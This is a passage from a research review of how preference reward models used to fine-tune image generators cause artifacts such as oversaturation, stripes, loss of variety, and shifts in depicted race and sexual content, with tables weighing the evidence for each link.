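| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 57.7 | 84.7 | 68.2 |
| HPSv3 | 80.6 | 57.5 | 84.6 | 68.1 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 59.6 | 84.2 | 67.1 |
| Ensemble of nine | 82.2 | 59.0 | 84.6 | 67.5 |

PickScore improved BrushNet the most, while HPSv2 hardly helped. For FLUX.1 Fill, the order was reversed. Shen, Yuan and colleagues' explanation is that untuned BrushNet already makes vibrant images, so more colour and detail makes them excessive, while FLUX.1 Fill makes plain images that can benefit from both. On this view, whether a reward's bias becomes an artifact depends on how the base model's images look before tuning.

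I would be surprised if that were entirely wrong, but the numbers can't carry it alone.

HPSv2 produced small gains on FLUX.1 Fill, 0.8 points on BrushBench and 1.2 on EditBench. Yuan and colleagues later reported a spread of about 0.4 to 0.5 points in GPT-4's scores for the untuned model. They also reported its EditBench average as 67.5 instead of 67.0, which reduces the EditBench gain to 0.7. PickScore's advantage of 2.5 to 3.3 points on BrushNet is much more reliable.

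Training on HPSv2's choices raised BrushNet's HPSv2 score on BrushBench by 0.31 but FLUX.1 Fill's by only 0.13. FLUX.1 Fill's images may look pleasant after this training partly because the training changed the model less. Training both models to the same HPSv2 gain would test this explanation.

Harder training exposed the problem with HPSv2. With more candidates per prompt and more training samples, the scores from HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor all improved, but GPT-4's score fell markedly in the later stages. Agreement among the four reward models did not protect against this decline, presumably because they share some of the same biases.

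Yuan and colleagues traced the difference between HPSv2 and PickScore to the human choices they were trained on. They sampled 1,000 pairs from each model's training data and had GPT-4 score the winning and losing images. In HPSv2's data, winning images scored 1.4 points higher than losing ones for brightness, 3.6 for composition and 4.1 for colour. In PickScore's data, the differences were 0.0, 0.2 and −0.2.

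This is good evidence about HPSv2, whose annotators evidently chose the more colourful image more often, but it explains PickScore less well. Training data in which colour makes no difference should produce a reward that does not depend on colour, not one that is higher for muted images. PickScore's users may have preferred something else that correlates with muted colour, or its images may look muted partly because they are viewed next to HPSv2's.

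### Changing one sentence of the reward

McAllister and colleagues compared five rewards for ordinary text-to-image generation. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on each reward for 200 epochs, with no KL penalty and no guidance. The rewards were PickScore alone, a vision-language model's judgment of prompt match alone, the two combined, and the prompt-match judgment combined with one of two questions, "Is this image of professional quality?" or "Does this image look photorealistic?"

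PickScore alone reportedly gave images a somewhat muted, recognizably AI-generated look. Adding the prompt-match question improved it. Prompt match alone produced no consistent style and obvious quality problems, as expected from a reward that doesn't constrain style. The professional-quality question often made images less photographic, while the photorealism question gave mostly realistic lighting and a consistent look.

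The last two runs used the same generator, tuning method, vision-language model and weight on the extra question (0.4), and differed only in the question's wording. So the drift away from photographs can't come from the vision-language model's architecture or from tuning in general. "Professional quality" apparently covers polished illustration as well as photography, and nothing in the reward favoured photographs. The evidence is a page of sample images, though, with no count of how many no longer looked like photographs.

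McAllister and colleagues also tried putting several goals into one question. The goal that was easiest to judge tended to dominate, and training largely neglected the vaguer ones. Scoring each goal with its own question worked much better.

All five runs lacked guidance, which raises contrast, so any of these images could look flatter as a result. But McAllister and colleagues describe only PickScore's images as muted. This and the BrushNet result are reasonable evidence that PickScore leads to more muted colour, at least under moderate optimization.

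Ma and colleagues used reward models to choose among finished images, without changing any generator's weights. For each prompt, they picked the generator with the highest average score out of four, then the highest-scoring image from that generator. They partly re-noised and regenerated the image, and repeated the cycle for four rounds. Selecting with PickScore led to images that had excessive colour saturation and didn't fit their prompts well. Selecting with ImageReward or HPSv2 led to some impressive images, but quality was unstable.

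The apparent conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the reward scores in this procedure also determine which generator is used. If PickScore favoured a generator with strong colours for more of the prompts, the saturation could come from that generator. Ma and colleagues were also presenting HPSv3 as the better alternative, and their finding rests on selected examples. The finding is still evidence against a simple rule that PickScore leads to muted colours.

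### Oily images and the CLIP remedy

In *DanceGRPO*, Xue and colleagues report that generators tuned on HPSv2.1 alone tend to produce unnatural, "oily" images, and that adding CLIP score as a second reward keeps the images more realistic. They compute each image's advantage separately for the two rewards and add the results, which prevents the reward with the larger numerical range from outweighing the other.

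*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same result from running DanceGRPO on the flow model FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1. The images often had excessive gloss and pronounced bright edges. The paper promotes a rival method, SRPO, but its description is more credible because it matches what DanceGRPO's developers had reported.

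It is less clear that CLIP itself removes the gloss. On FLUX, tuning on HPSv2.1 alone raised the HPSv2.1 score from 0.304 to 0.372, while tuning on the mixture raised it only to 0.343. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the two runs reached 0.365 and 0.335. The mixed runs were therefore less optimized against HPSv2.1, and stopping the HPSv2.1-only run on FLUX at 0.343 might have given equally natural pictures. Xue and colleagues don't report that comparison.

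Adding CLIP to the HPSv2.1 reward helped FLUX images match their prompts. HPSv2.1 alone lowered the GenEval score from 0.659 to 0.561, while the mixture of HPSv2.1 and CLIP raised it to 0.687. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, HPSv2.1 alone raised GenEval from 0.421 to 0.521, and adding CLIP made almost no difference.

Training with a version of HPS as the reward improved prompt match in two weaker models, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Janus-Pro 1B, but damaged it in two stronger ones, FLUX and Janus-Pro 7B. This is probably because a weak generator can raise its score by drawing recognizable objects, which also improves prompt match. A strong generator already draws them, so most of the remaining gain comes from colour, gloss and detail. Apple's DiT-Air doesn't fit this pattern. Its GenEval score was already high and rose further under HPSv2, perhaps because training stopped early.

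Sampler settings can also cause faults in these runs. When Xue and colleagues varied how much randomness the sampler adds during training on FLUX, levels above 0.3 sometimes left the tuned model producing noisy images. Someone who saw only those images might wrongly blame the reward model, HPSv2.1.

### The list of tints

The SRPO paper also contains the most specific claims about colour. In the introduction, Shen, Li and colleagues associate HPSv2 with a red tint, PickScore with a purple one, and ImageReward with overexposure in parts of the picture. Later they describe CLIPScore's underexposure as offsetting HPSv2.1's oversaturation. This list would be very useful to someone trying to identify which reward a developer had used, so the source of each claim matters.

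Shen, Li and colleagues tuned FLUX on both HPSv2.1 and PickScore, so they may well have seen the red and purple tints in their own runs. But they report no average hue, count of tinted images or comparison with the base model. None of the other studies here mentions red under HPSv2 or purple under PickScore. The PickScore findings of muted colour don't rule out a purple cast, because hue and saturation are separate properties.

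The link between ImageReward and overexposure has even less support. The paper's main experiments use ImageReward only for evaluation, not as a training reward. The ReFL images described earlier did come from a model tuned on ImageReward, and they showed excess detail and fine noise.

Shen, Li and colleagues cite *DanceGRPO* for the claim that optimizing for CLIPScore makes images darker. The main text of *DanceGRPO* describes the HPSv2.1 images as oily and credits CLIP with preserving realism, which is a different effect from darkening. *DanceGRPO* also reports tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 on CLIP score alone, which raised the score from 0.363 to 0.421, but it discusses the scores from that run and not the exposure of the images.

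Of these items, only HPSv2.1's oversaturation is well supported. The Janus-Pro and BrushNet results for HPSv2 support it, and Shen, Li and colleagues saw it in their own tests when they removed the part of their method that reduces the weight of late sampling steps. The images became oversaturated, with unnatural textures.

Shen, Li and colleagues also tested directly whether the sampling step matters, this time with PickScore. They trained one model on the earliest quarter of the noise levels, one on the last quarter and one on the whole range. Annotators compared the three outputs for 200 prompts and marked the worst if it looked too saturated, too smooth or short of detail. They marked far more images from the model trained on the last quarter. Shen, Li and colleagues attribute this to PickScore's preference for smooth images, but the question combined saturation and smoothness, so the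 result can't show which of them annotators saw. It does show that the same reward can produce more or fewer visible faults depending on which steps the training changes.

Artifacts can also depend on the prompt given to the reward model. SRPO steers training by adding style words to that prompt. With HPSv2.1 as the reward model and "Cyberpunk" as the style word, the tuned model produced grid-like artifacts, which Shen, Li and colleagues attribute to the rarity of that style in the reward model's training data. Common words such as "painting" worked well.

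### Which reward, which artifact

While building the dataset for HPSv3, Ma and colleagues found that the LAION aesthetic predictor gives oil paintings especially high scores. This fits the earlier finding that tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 on that predictor with DDPO produced animals that looked painted. Ma and colleagues retrained a similar predictor on 20,000 newly annotated images before using it to select photographs.

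The table rates how well the evidence links each artifact to its reward. A low rating means the link is poorly tested, but the artifact may still be real.

| Reward | Artifact | Base model | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 and HPSv2.1 | Vivid or oversaturated colour | Janus-Pro, BrushNet, FLUX.1-dev; slight in FLUX.1 Fill | Strong: separate groups, several tuning methods, and a matching bias in the training data |
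| HPSv2 | Bright, busy scenes | BrushNet; slight in FLUX.1 Fill | Moderate: matched runs and GPT-4 scores, from one group |
| HPSv2.1 | Gloss, "oily" surfaces | FLUX.1-dev | Moderate: two groups describe it, neither counts it |
| HPSv2 and HPSv2.1 | Weaker prompt match | Janus-Pro 7B, FLUX; mostly absent in Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Moderate: benchmark scores, but the effect depends on the base model |
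| PickScore | Muted colour | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, BrushNet | Moderate to weak: two groups agree, but Ma and colleagues saw oversaturation |
| PickScore | Smooth surfaces | FLUX.1-dev | Weak: annotators judged smoothness and saturation together |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | Painterly style | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Moderate: tuned images and a separate finding about the predictor |
| Grounding DINO, ORM | Plain scenes with a central object | Janus-Pro | Moderate: matched runs, from one group |
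| "Professional quality" question | Drift away from photographs | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Moderate to weak: a very clean comparison, but only sample images |
| HPSv2, Grounding DINO, ORM | Broken or duplicated shapes | Janus-Pro | Strong that tuning fails to remove them; weak that it adds them |
| HPSv2; PickScore | Reddish tint; purple tint | FLUX.1-dev, probably | Very weak: stated without measurements |
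| ImageReward | Overexposure | None named | Very weak: stated without a training run |
| CLIPScore | Underexposure | None named | Very weak: the main text of the cited paper describes something else |

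## Experiments that optimize single images with a frozen generator

Even in the best-matched comparisons above, training changed the generator's weights, so a fault could come from the training process instead of the reward. A simpler kind of experiment keeps the weights fixed and, for one image at a time, adjusts only the random noise from which the generator made it.

### How ReNO works

Eyring and colleagues designed ReNO to improve images, but it is also a convenient way to test a reward model. A frozen one-step generator always produces the same image from the same prompt and starting noise, so for a given prompt, only the noise can change the image.

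ReNO starts from ordinary random noise, generates the image and scores it. It then follows the gradient of the score back through the reward model and the generator to the noise, and shifts the noise slightly in the direction that raises the score. After 50 such updates, it returns the highest-scoring image it has produced. Each update is

ε_(t+1) = ε_t + η · ∇[K(ε_t) + λ · R(G(ε_t, p), p)]

Here t counts updates, ε_t is the current noise, G(ε_t, p) is the image the generator makes from that noise for prompt p, and R is the reward. The gradient ∇ is taken with respect to the noise, η is the step size, and λ is the weight of the reward. Each update changes the noise slightly to raise the reward while keeping the noise plausible.

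The term K handles plausibility:

K(ε) = (d − 1) · log‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖² / 2

where d is how many numbers make up the noise and ‖ε‖ is its length as a vector. K is largest when the length is √(d − 1), and random noise nearly always has a length close to that. For 16,384 numbers, a typical size for a 512-pixel image, this is about 128. But K checks only the length, so the noise can score well on it and still contain a pattern that random sampling would almost never produce. ReNO also caps the size of the gradient, which prevents any single update from moving the noise very far.

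ReNO avoids the unstable gradients of long sampling chains by using one-step generators, which are trained to imitate a slower model. With the same CLIP objective, ReNO takes about 10 seconds per image, while DOODL, an earlier method that optimizes noise through 50 steps, takes about 20 minutes.

### What freezing the weights rules out and what it hides

ReNO keeps the generator's weights fixed and optimizes each image separately, so drift can't build up in the weights as it can in policy-gradient tuning. If the same change appears in hundreds of these images, the possible causes are therefore the reward, the generator's existing tendencies and the search through noise. A control objective can help separate the effect of the reward from the other two.

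A frozen generator can produce only images that it could already make from some starting noise, so ReNO's images probably show less of the artifacts that a generator has to learn through tuning, such as a grid that recurs for every prompt.

Optimizing single images with a frozen generator also can't show the generator's outputs gradually becoming alike. When Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on PickScore with a group-relative method, one measure of variety fell from 0.75 to 0.38. ReNO with four combined rewards instead made the images from SD-Turbo, a one-step model, more varied. The average similarity between images for the same prompt fell from 0.77 to 0.71. SD-Turbo had less variety than its slower parent model to begin with, which left room for improvement.

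Eyring and colleagues argue that a well-calibrated frozen generator shouldn't show reward hacking as long as the noise stays close to ordinary noise. Most of their results fit this. Optimizing SD-Turbo's noise for HPSv2 alone raised a score for giving objects the right colours from 0.55 to 0.64, whereas training Janus-Pro 7B and FLUX on versions of HPSv2 made them follow prompts less closely. The exception was the LAION aesthetic predictor. When they briefly tried it as an objective, its score rose but the pictures didn't always look better.

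Plausible noise should lead to a plausible picture, but the picture may still differ from the original in ways nobody requested.

### More sexual images, especially of women

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looked for such changes in pictures of people. It ran ReNO for 100 updates per image on three one-step generators: SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and PixArt-α DMD. It used five rewards, one at a time: PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2, CLIP and the LAION aesthetic predictor.

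A sixth objective, used as the control, measures only how much fine, high-frequency detail an image contains, so it uses no human preferences or captions. The paper's main text describes this objective as adding fine detail, but the formula in the supplement rewards removing it.

The first experiment used prompts that combined two genders, six racial or ethnic groups and 35 everyday situations, such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". A classifier assigned each image to one of four levels of sexual content before and after optimization, and the researchers flagged every image rated above "neutral".

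PickScore produced the largest increase, raising the share of flagged images by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The paper writes these as percentages, but they are average changes in a yes-or-no label. If 5 in 100 images of women were flagged at first, about 24 would be flagged afterward. The largest increase for any pairing of reward and generator was 25 points, for PickScore with PixArt-α DMD. In example images, people lose clothes and take up sexualized poses as the optimization proceeds.

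The second measure was skin exposure. A segmentation model labelled the parts of each person, and the researchers computed

skin exposure = body skin / (body skin + face skin + clothes + hair)

with each part measured in pixels. They left the face out of the numerator so that a close-up portrait wouldn't count as exposed. Under PickScore, skin exposure rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men, compared with 2.7 times for the flagged images.

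Comparing each image with its own earlier version reduces the effect of classifier error. A classifier that flags too many women would flag them both before and after optimization, so much of the error would cancel. But if the classifier reacts more strongly to bare skin on women, the same change of clothing would register more often for them and exaggerate the gap. The skin measure is a useful check because it involves no judgment about what is sexual, though a new pose or a tighter crop can change it even if the clothes stay the same. The two measures are unlikely to be wrong in the same way, so their similar ratios make the gender gap fairly convincing.

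The effect also occurs outside ReNO. Jena and colleagues tuned generators' weights and report, without giving counts, that the models tuned on PickScore produced more sexual images than those tuned on HPSv2, even for innocent prompts.

### Did PickScore learn this from its users?

Jena and colleagues blame the many sexual prompts in Pick-a-Pic, the collection of user choices used to train PickScore. Many of the prompts for HPSv2, by contrast, were cleaned up with ChatGPT. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025), which trains a generator on a later version of Pick-a-Pic, warns that the generator could produce sexual images.

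An audit of Pick-a-Pic by Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024), *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, further supports this explanation. The researchers drew ten random samples of 1,000 comparisons, kept the image the user preferred in each, and ran an object detector on the images. Labels such as "naked" and "lingerie" often appeared with "woman" or "girl". Some of the prompts were as plain as "An asian woman". The researchers also found child sexual abuse material and told Pick-a-Pic's creators, who took the dataset offline. The creators had filtered the prompts for sexual keywords, but such a filter can't catch a sexual image made from an innocent prompt.

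This suggests that users chose nudity over clothing but doesn't show it, because the audit covered only the winning images. If both images in a pair were nude, PickScore could learn nothing about nudity from the choice between them. A better test would take the pairs in which only one image is sexual and count how often that image won.

Pick-a-Pic can't fully explain the gap between women and men. On SD-Turbo, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor also raised the share of flagged images more for women than for men, and neither was trained on Pick-a-Pic. The generators or the web images CLIP was trained on may contribute.

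### People who change race

The second experiment covered 15 occupations with prompts that didn't mention race or gender, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". One-step generators give little variety for such prompts, so the researchers first searched for starting noise that would produce, say, a Black female doctor from the neutral prompt. Then they ran ReNO from that noise and checked whether the person's apparent race or gender changed.

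To classify the people in the generated images, they used portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had stated their own race and gender. They averaged the CLIP embeddings of the portraits in each of eight groups, then assigned each generated image to the group with the most similar average. They also ran each objective in reverse, searching for noise that lowers the score. The table, from Abdel Magid and colleagues, combines results from the three generators.

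| Objective | Black to White, score raised | Black to White, score lowered | White stays White, score raised | White stays White, score lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 86.1% | 23.6% | 99.1% | 69.3% |
| ImageReward | 80.5% | 21.3% | 96.7% | 85.9% |
| CLIP | 32.8% | 8.2% | 86.6% | 90.4% |
| PickScore | 8.0% | 20.6% | 78.4% | 88.8% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 5.7% | 31.2% | 63.6% | 88.2% |
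| Control | 10.4% | 7.8% | 90.3% | 94.6% |

The control changed few Black subjects in either direction, so the confusion about whether it adds or removes detail matters little here. ImageReward also changed 38.6% of women into men, but only 9.6% of men into women. The control changed 8.8% of women into men.

One alternative explanation is that the starting noise was fragile. The researchers had to search for noise that produced a Black doctor, and almost any disturbance might return the generator to its usual White one. The control should capture this effect, but only if it moved the noise about as far as the rewards did. The reversed runs are stronger evidence against this explanation, because a generator returning to its usual output wouldn't make White subjects stop being classified as White. That happened to 31% of White subjects when optimization lowered the HPSv2 score, compared with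 1% when it raised the score.

The rewards don't all shift subjects' race in the same direction. Raising PickScore changed 16.1% of White subjects into Black ones, twice the rate of the opposite change, and raising the aesthetic predictor's score moved more than a third of White subjects into other groups. Adjusted for each score's range, ReNO's default weights emphasize ImageReward eight times as much as PickScore, which may explain some of the difference between the two.

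Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored existing sets of near-identical pictures that differ mainly in the subject's race or gender. HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest and Asian subjects lowest on average, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". These rankings match the optimization results, in which Asian subjects changed to White 93.2% of the time under HPSv2 and 83.7% under ImageReward, even more often than Black subjects did. PickScore also slightly favoured White subjects in these sets, but optimizing for it mostly shifted subjects away from White.

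### How far to trust the race labels

The classifier had to put everyone into one of four racial groups, and some of its labels look unreliable. It labeled the subjects of the 1,800 starting images as 1,114 White, 461 Black, 147 Asian and 78 Latino, while an even split would have put 450 in each group. The researchers take this to mean that the search for starting noise often failed, but the classifier may also label too many people White. Even under the control, a third of the Latino subjects became White, so the Latino figures deserve little weight.

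Lighting is a more serious concern for HPSv2, which also favours bright, vivid images. If optimization brightened a picture of a Black doctor, the CLIP embedding might move closer to the White average without any change in the doctor's features. The researchers rejected a skin-tone classifier because lighting affected it too much. CLIP embeddings capture more than skin tone, but the researchers don't show that they are insensitive to brightness. A second control that only brightened the image would have shown whether brightness alone moves the embedding towards the White average.

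I doubt lighting explains most of an 86% rate. The paper's pictures show people whose features change, and the scoring test used the datasets' own labels, not this classifier's. Zhang and colleagues had also earlier found a narrower range of skin tones after tuning the weights of Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward. The direction of the effect is well supported for HPSv2 and ImageReward, but the exact percentages are less certain.

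### Are these visual artifacts?

When optimization adds warm light to pictures that didn't need it, just because it raises the score, the light becomes a colour cast. The change from a Black doctor to a White one is the same kind of artifact. Neither warm light nor a White doctor is a flaw in itself. The change of race is harder to spot because it shows up only when someone compares the image with its earlier version or looks at many images together, whereas a colour cast is often visible in one picture.

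The scoring tests offer a partial explanation. For occupations, the gap between the scores for women's and men's faces tended to follow the share of women in that job in US labour statistics. The rewards seem to score the most common depiction as a better match for the prompt. If so, they may also narrow other content, such as how a house or a wedding looks, but these experiments tested only images of people.

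The main objection to calling these changes artifacts is that viewers may like the results. Hardly anyone wants a grid across the sky, but some of the users who supplied PickScore's training data may well have preferred the more sexual picture. In that case the score predicts their choices correctly, and a more accurate model of those users would have the same fault. The experiment also doesn't establish over-optimization in the strict sense, because Abdel Magid and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the images before and after optimization. It does show that optimizing for a reward can change who appears in a picture and how much clothing they wear, without any change to the generator's weights.

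## Training runs followed over time: when each artifact appears

ReNO didn't change the generator's weights, so it couldn't reveal faults that build up in them over a long training run. To find out when those faults appear, researchers have to save the generator at intervals and examine the images each version generates. Few papers do this in detail. The fullest record comes from McAllister and colleagues, who tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for up to 1,000 epochs with two methods, Flow-GRPO and one of their own, and described the images at particular epochs. In their runs, an epoch is one round of generating 864 images and training on them. The reward was PickScore plus a tenth of a vision-language model's prompt-match score, and they used neither guidance nor KL regularization.

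### Two ways to update the same generator

Flow-GRPO, one of the policy-gradient methods described earlier, reinforces the random nudges that produced above-average images. The 40 nudges used to generate each image are independent, so Flow-GRPO also reinforces those that made an above-average image worse.

The paired-sample method compares two images made from the same starting noise, which share a layout but differ in detail. If x and y are the finished images and R is the reward, the update points in the direction

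(R(y) − R(x)) · (y − x)

The direction is always toward the higher-scoring image, because a negative difference in reward reverses it. Training then shifts the velocity in that direction at every step of both paths. In practice, the method also divides y − x by its squared size. Images that differ more also tend to differ more in reward, so without this correction the size of the difference would count twice.

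If one picture of a tractor scores higher than another because its wheels are rounder, and it also happens to have a bird in the sky, the update makes both rounder wheels and birds more likely. But the next pair will differ in some other irrelevant way, and over hundreds of pairs these accidental effects mostly cancel.

### The images, epoch by epoch

With the paired method, images looked best at around epoch 200. After that they lost variety, and their colours grew steadily more saturated.

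Flow-GRPO improved slowly for about 500 epochs, then artifacts began to come and go. Vertical stripes were visible at epoch 600. At epoch 670 the generator drew most prompts in a simple cartoon style. Strong horizontal stripes covered the images at epoch 830 and had disappeared by epoch 835. The cartoon style was back at epoch 1,000.

The table converts these epochs into other units. The paired method updates the weights four times per epoch and Flow-GRPO twice. The hours are calculated from the running time measured on an Nvidia H200 GPU, which was 1,625 seconds per epoch for the paired method and 2,737 for Flow-GRPO.

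| What happened | Method | Epoch | Images generated | Weight updates | H200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best images, before saturation and loss of variety | Paired | 200 | 173,000 | 800 | 90 |
| End of steady improvement | Flow-GRPO | 500 | 432,000 | 1,000 | 380 |
| Vertical stripes | Flow-GRPO | 600 | 518,000 | 1,200 | 456 |
| Cartoon style | Flow-GRPO | 670 | 579,000 | 1,340 | 509 |
| Strong horizontal stripes | Flow-GRPO | 830 | 717,000 | 1,660 | 631 |
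| Horizontal stripes gone | Flow-GRPO | 835 | 721,000 | 1,670 | 635 |
| Cartoon style again | Flow-GRPO | 1,000 | 864,000 | 2,000 | 760 |

These times show when each fault was observed, and it may have started somewhat earlier. They also seem to come from a single run of each method, so the stripes could well appear at other epochs with a different random seed. The turning points at 200 and 500 were judged by eye.

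### Faults that the reward doesn't explain

McAllister and colleagues attribute the stripes and style changes to the drift described earlier, which comes from noise in Flow-GRPO's updates. A random nudge in a space of d dimensions has about 1/√d of its length along any one direction. For an image stored as 16,384 numbers, that fraction is 1/128. Averaging over many images reduces the noise because the useful parts add up while the random parts partly cancel, but some noise always remains.

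The problem may get worse late in a run. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) points out that when all the images in a group score almost the same, dividing by the group's standard deviation turns tiny and often meaningless differences into large advantages. Removing that division improved image quality somewhat in the paper's tests. This amplification of small differences could be one reason Flow-GRPO's stripes appeared only after hundreds of epochs, when the easy gains were probably over.

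The best evidence for the drift explanation comes from comparing Flow-GRPO with the paired method at equal reward. At epoch 830, Flow-GRPO's images had strong horizontal stripes. The paired method had reached about the same reward by epoch 70, and its images had no stripes. McAllister and colleagues never saw stripes with the paired method, even after equally long training. So neither reaching that reward nor training that long is enough to produce stripes.

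The stripes disappeared within five epochs of Flow-GRPO, or only ten weight updates, which is further evidence that the reward did not cause them. If stripes raised the score, training should have kept them. McAllister and colleagues infer that the reward probably penalizes stripes weakly.

Noisy updates may not be the whole explanation, because the two methods differ in other ways. Flow-GRPO's sampler gives the network a slightly wrong noise level at each step and sometimes adds too much noise. Replacing only the sampler raised a prompt-match score at epoch 200 from 71.1 to 76.7, and also switching to paired updates raised it to 82.1. These scores don't show which change removed the stripes. The paired method also used a learning rate of 0.00003, a tenth of the usual Flow-GRPO setting. Larger steps could make the weights swing back and forth, which would fit a fault that vanishes within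 ten updates.

Another set of runs shows how much the algorithm can change the look of the images under one reward. McAllister and colleagues varied how the paired method spreads its randomness over the sampling steps, training each version for 200 epochs:

| Where the randomness went | Update weighted equally across steps? | Typical look |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all steps | Yes | Good quality and balanced tones |
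| Evenly over all steps | No | Too dark, with somewhat less contrast |
| A random stretch of steps | Yes | Good quality and contrast, more often cartoon-like |
| A random stretch of steps | No | Overexposed, simplified and very cartoon-like |
| Only the starting noise | Yes | Low detail, a watercolour look, far too much contrast |
| Only the starting noise | No | Decent quality, slightly dark, exaggerated backgrounds |

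The SRPO paper associated overexposure with ImageReward and underexposure with CLIPScore. Here both appeared under a single reward that contained neither model, which is another reason to doubt that an image's exposure can identify which reward the generator was trained on.

The steady rise in saturation looks more like an effect of the reward, because it continued in one direction. However, PickScore began to fall once the colours were extremely saturated, so it can't have been driving the increase at that stage. This fits the muted look that PickScore alone produced at epoch 200. Perhaps the prompt-match score favoured stronger colour, or saturation was a side effect of the paired updates. Even a fault that grows steadily may therefore not be something the preference model favours.

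### A second explanation for the stripes

In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tuned another generator, FLUX.1-dev, with DanceGRPO, and its images also developed distinct horizontal and vertical stripes. Their FLUX runs rewarded either passing GenEval's object checks or spelling requested words correctly, so stripes can evidently appear without a model of human preference in the reward. The runs lasted 1,260 and 540 steps, but the paper doesn't report when the stripes first appeared.

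Wang and colleagues also blame the algorithm, but they point to a broken safety mechanism. Policy-gradient methods often train several times on one batch of images, so the generator being updated is slightly newer than the one that drew them. The method compares the two versions through the ratio

r = p_new(step) / p_old(step)

which is how likely the new version is to take a given sampling step, relative to the old one. Clipping removes the incentive to push a step further once r leaves a narrow band around 1. In the usual Flow-GRPO settings, the band runs from 0.9999 to 1.0001.

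In a flow model, the average of log r works out to

−‖Δμ‖² / (2σ² · dt)

where Δμ is how far training has shifted the predicted step, σ is the noise level and dt is the length of the step. This can't be positive, so the ratios tend to fall below 1. Wang and colleagues counted how often each limit applied in Flow-GRPO. The upper limit, which should restrain the push toward high-scoring images, never applied at all. The lower limit applied often, but only at the last sampling step.

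Their repair recentres the ratios and evens out the size of the updates across sampling steps, which had varied about 20-fold. They measured image quality as the average of HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, with the base model set to 1. After Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was trained for 480 steps to spell correctly, quality was 0.88 with ordinary Flow-GRPO and 0.99 with the repair, although spelling accuracy was almost the same (0.94 and 0.93). With DanceGRPO on FLUX and GenEval as the reward, quality was 0.88 without the repair and 1.02 with it.

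These comparisons hold both the reward and its final level nearly constant, so they are good evidence that the algorithm matters. They are weaker evidence about clipping itself, because the repaired runs also used a lower learning rate (a third of the original on Stable Diffusion and two-thirds on FLUX). However, Wang and colleagues also tested the parts of the repair separately, and recentring the ratios alone considerably reduced the loss of quality.

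Failed clipping and noisy updates could easily act together, since weak clipping would let a noisy update move the generator further. A long Flow-GRPO run with only the clipping repaired and the learning rate unchanged would help separate their effects.

### When text takes over the picture

The spelling reward produced a much faster collapse. He and colleagues, who used the same reward, give its formula as

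reward = max(1 − N_e / N_ref, 0)

where N_e is the number of edits needed to turn the text in the image into the requested text, and N_ref is the length of the requested text. For the prompt "A storefront with 'GARDO' written on it", the word alone on a blank background would get full marks.

Wang and colleagues show images from successive stages of a Flow-GRPO run. Quality began to decline around the middle of training, and lettering then filled more and more of the picture until the rest of the scene was gone. If the pictures span the full 480-step run, the decline began near step 240. This is severe prompt neglect, and the reward clearly caused it, because it scores only the words in the image.

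Images from a 1,020-step run on PickScore got worse less obviously. Faces became nearly identical across different starting noise, and bodies had distorted proportions, yet the average quality score rose to 1.16, well above the base model's. A researcher who used a fall in other reward models' scores to mark the start of over-optimization would have found none in this run.

Wang and colleagues also examined the predictions of a badly over-optimized generator partway through sampling. At the early, noisy steps, the layout was already settled and very plain, such as a dog and a table with little around them. At the last steps, the generator failed to refine details and left noise behind. The same generator can therefore produce both sameness and speckle, with the sameness arising early in sampling and the speckle late.

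### How KL regularization and guidance change the timing

He et al. provide some of the few figures on how a KL penalty changes the course of training. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval with Flow-GRPO and with DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement learning method that trains the velocity directly without computing the probability of each sampling step. They tracked side effects with HPSv3 and a separate measure of variety, neither of which was used as a reward.

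| Method | KL weight | Steps | GenEval (the reward) | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | – | – | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0 | 2,000 | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| Flow-GRPO, without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.01 | 2,000 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0 | 400 | 0.94 | 5.66 | 11.8 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.04 | 400 | 0.72 | 11.51 | 13.9 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.04 | 1,200 | 0.90 | 10.04 | 13.7 |

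Without a penalty, Flow-GRPO eventually produced noisy images with blurred backgrounds and ripples beside sharp edges. With a penalty, DiffusionNFT's HPSv3 score was above the base model's at step 400 but had dropped by step 1,200, as its GenEval score rose from 0.72 to 0.90. Its LAION aesthetic score also fell, from 4.87 to 4.55. The penalty seems to have delayed part of the damage, and anyone who stopped training at step 400 could have concluded that the penalty prevented it.

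McAllister and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.04 to both of their methods. The penalty preserved more variety but kept prompt match and preference scores lower, and the paired method would have needed a weaker penalty for the best balance. They report these runs using scores for prompt match, preference and variety. A stripe pattern could appear or disappear without changing any of these scores much, so it remains unclear whether the penalty would have prevented the stripes.

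The supplement to *GRPO-Guard* reports that a penalty weight of 0.04 made Flow-GRPO learn spelling much more slowly. A penalized run may therefore look clean only because it hasn't yet reached the reward at which a fault appears.

Guidance affects the timing differently. In McAllister and colleagues' guided runs, at medium and high strength, the images were already good at the start, and training did little except add some background detail. The large score differences between guided and unguided runs narrowed over time. Much of the apparent early progress in an unguided run may therefore be the generator learning to produce what guidance already provides.

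### Why steps, epochs and GPU hours don't match

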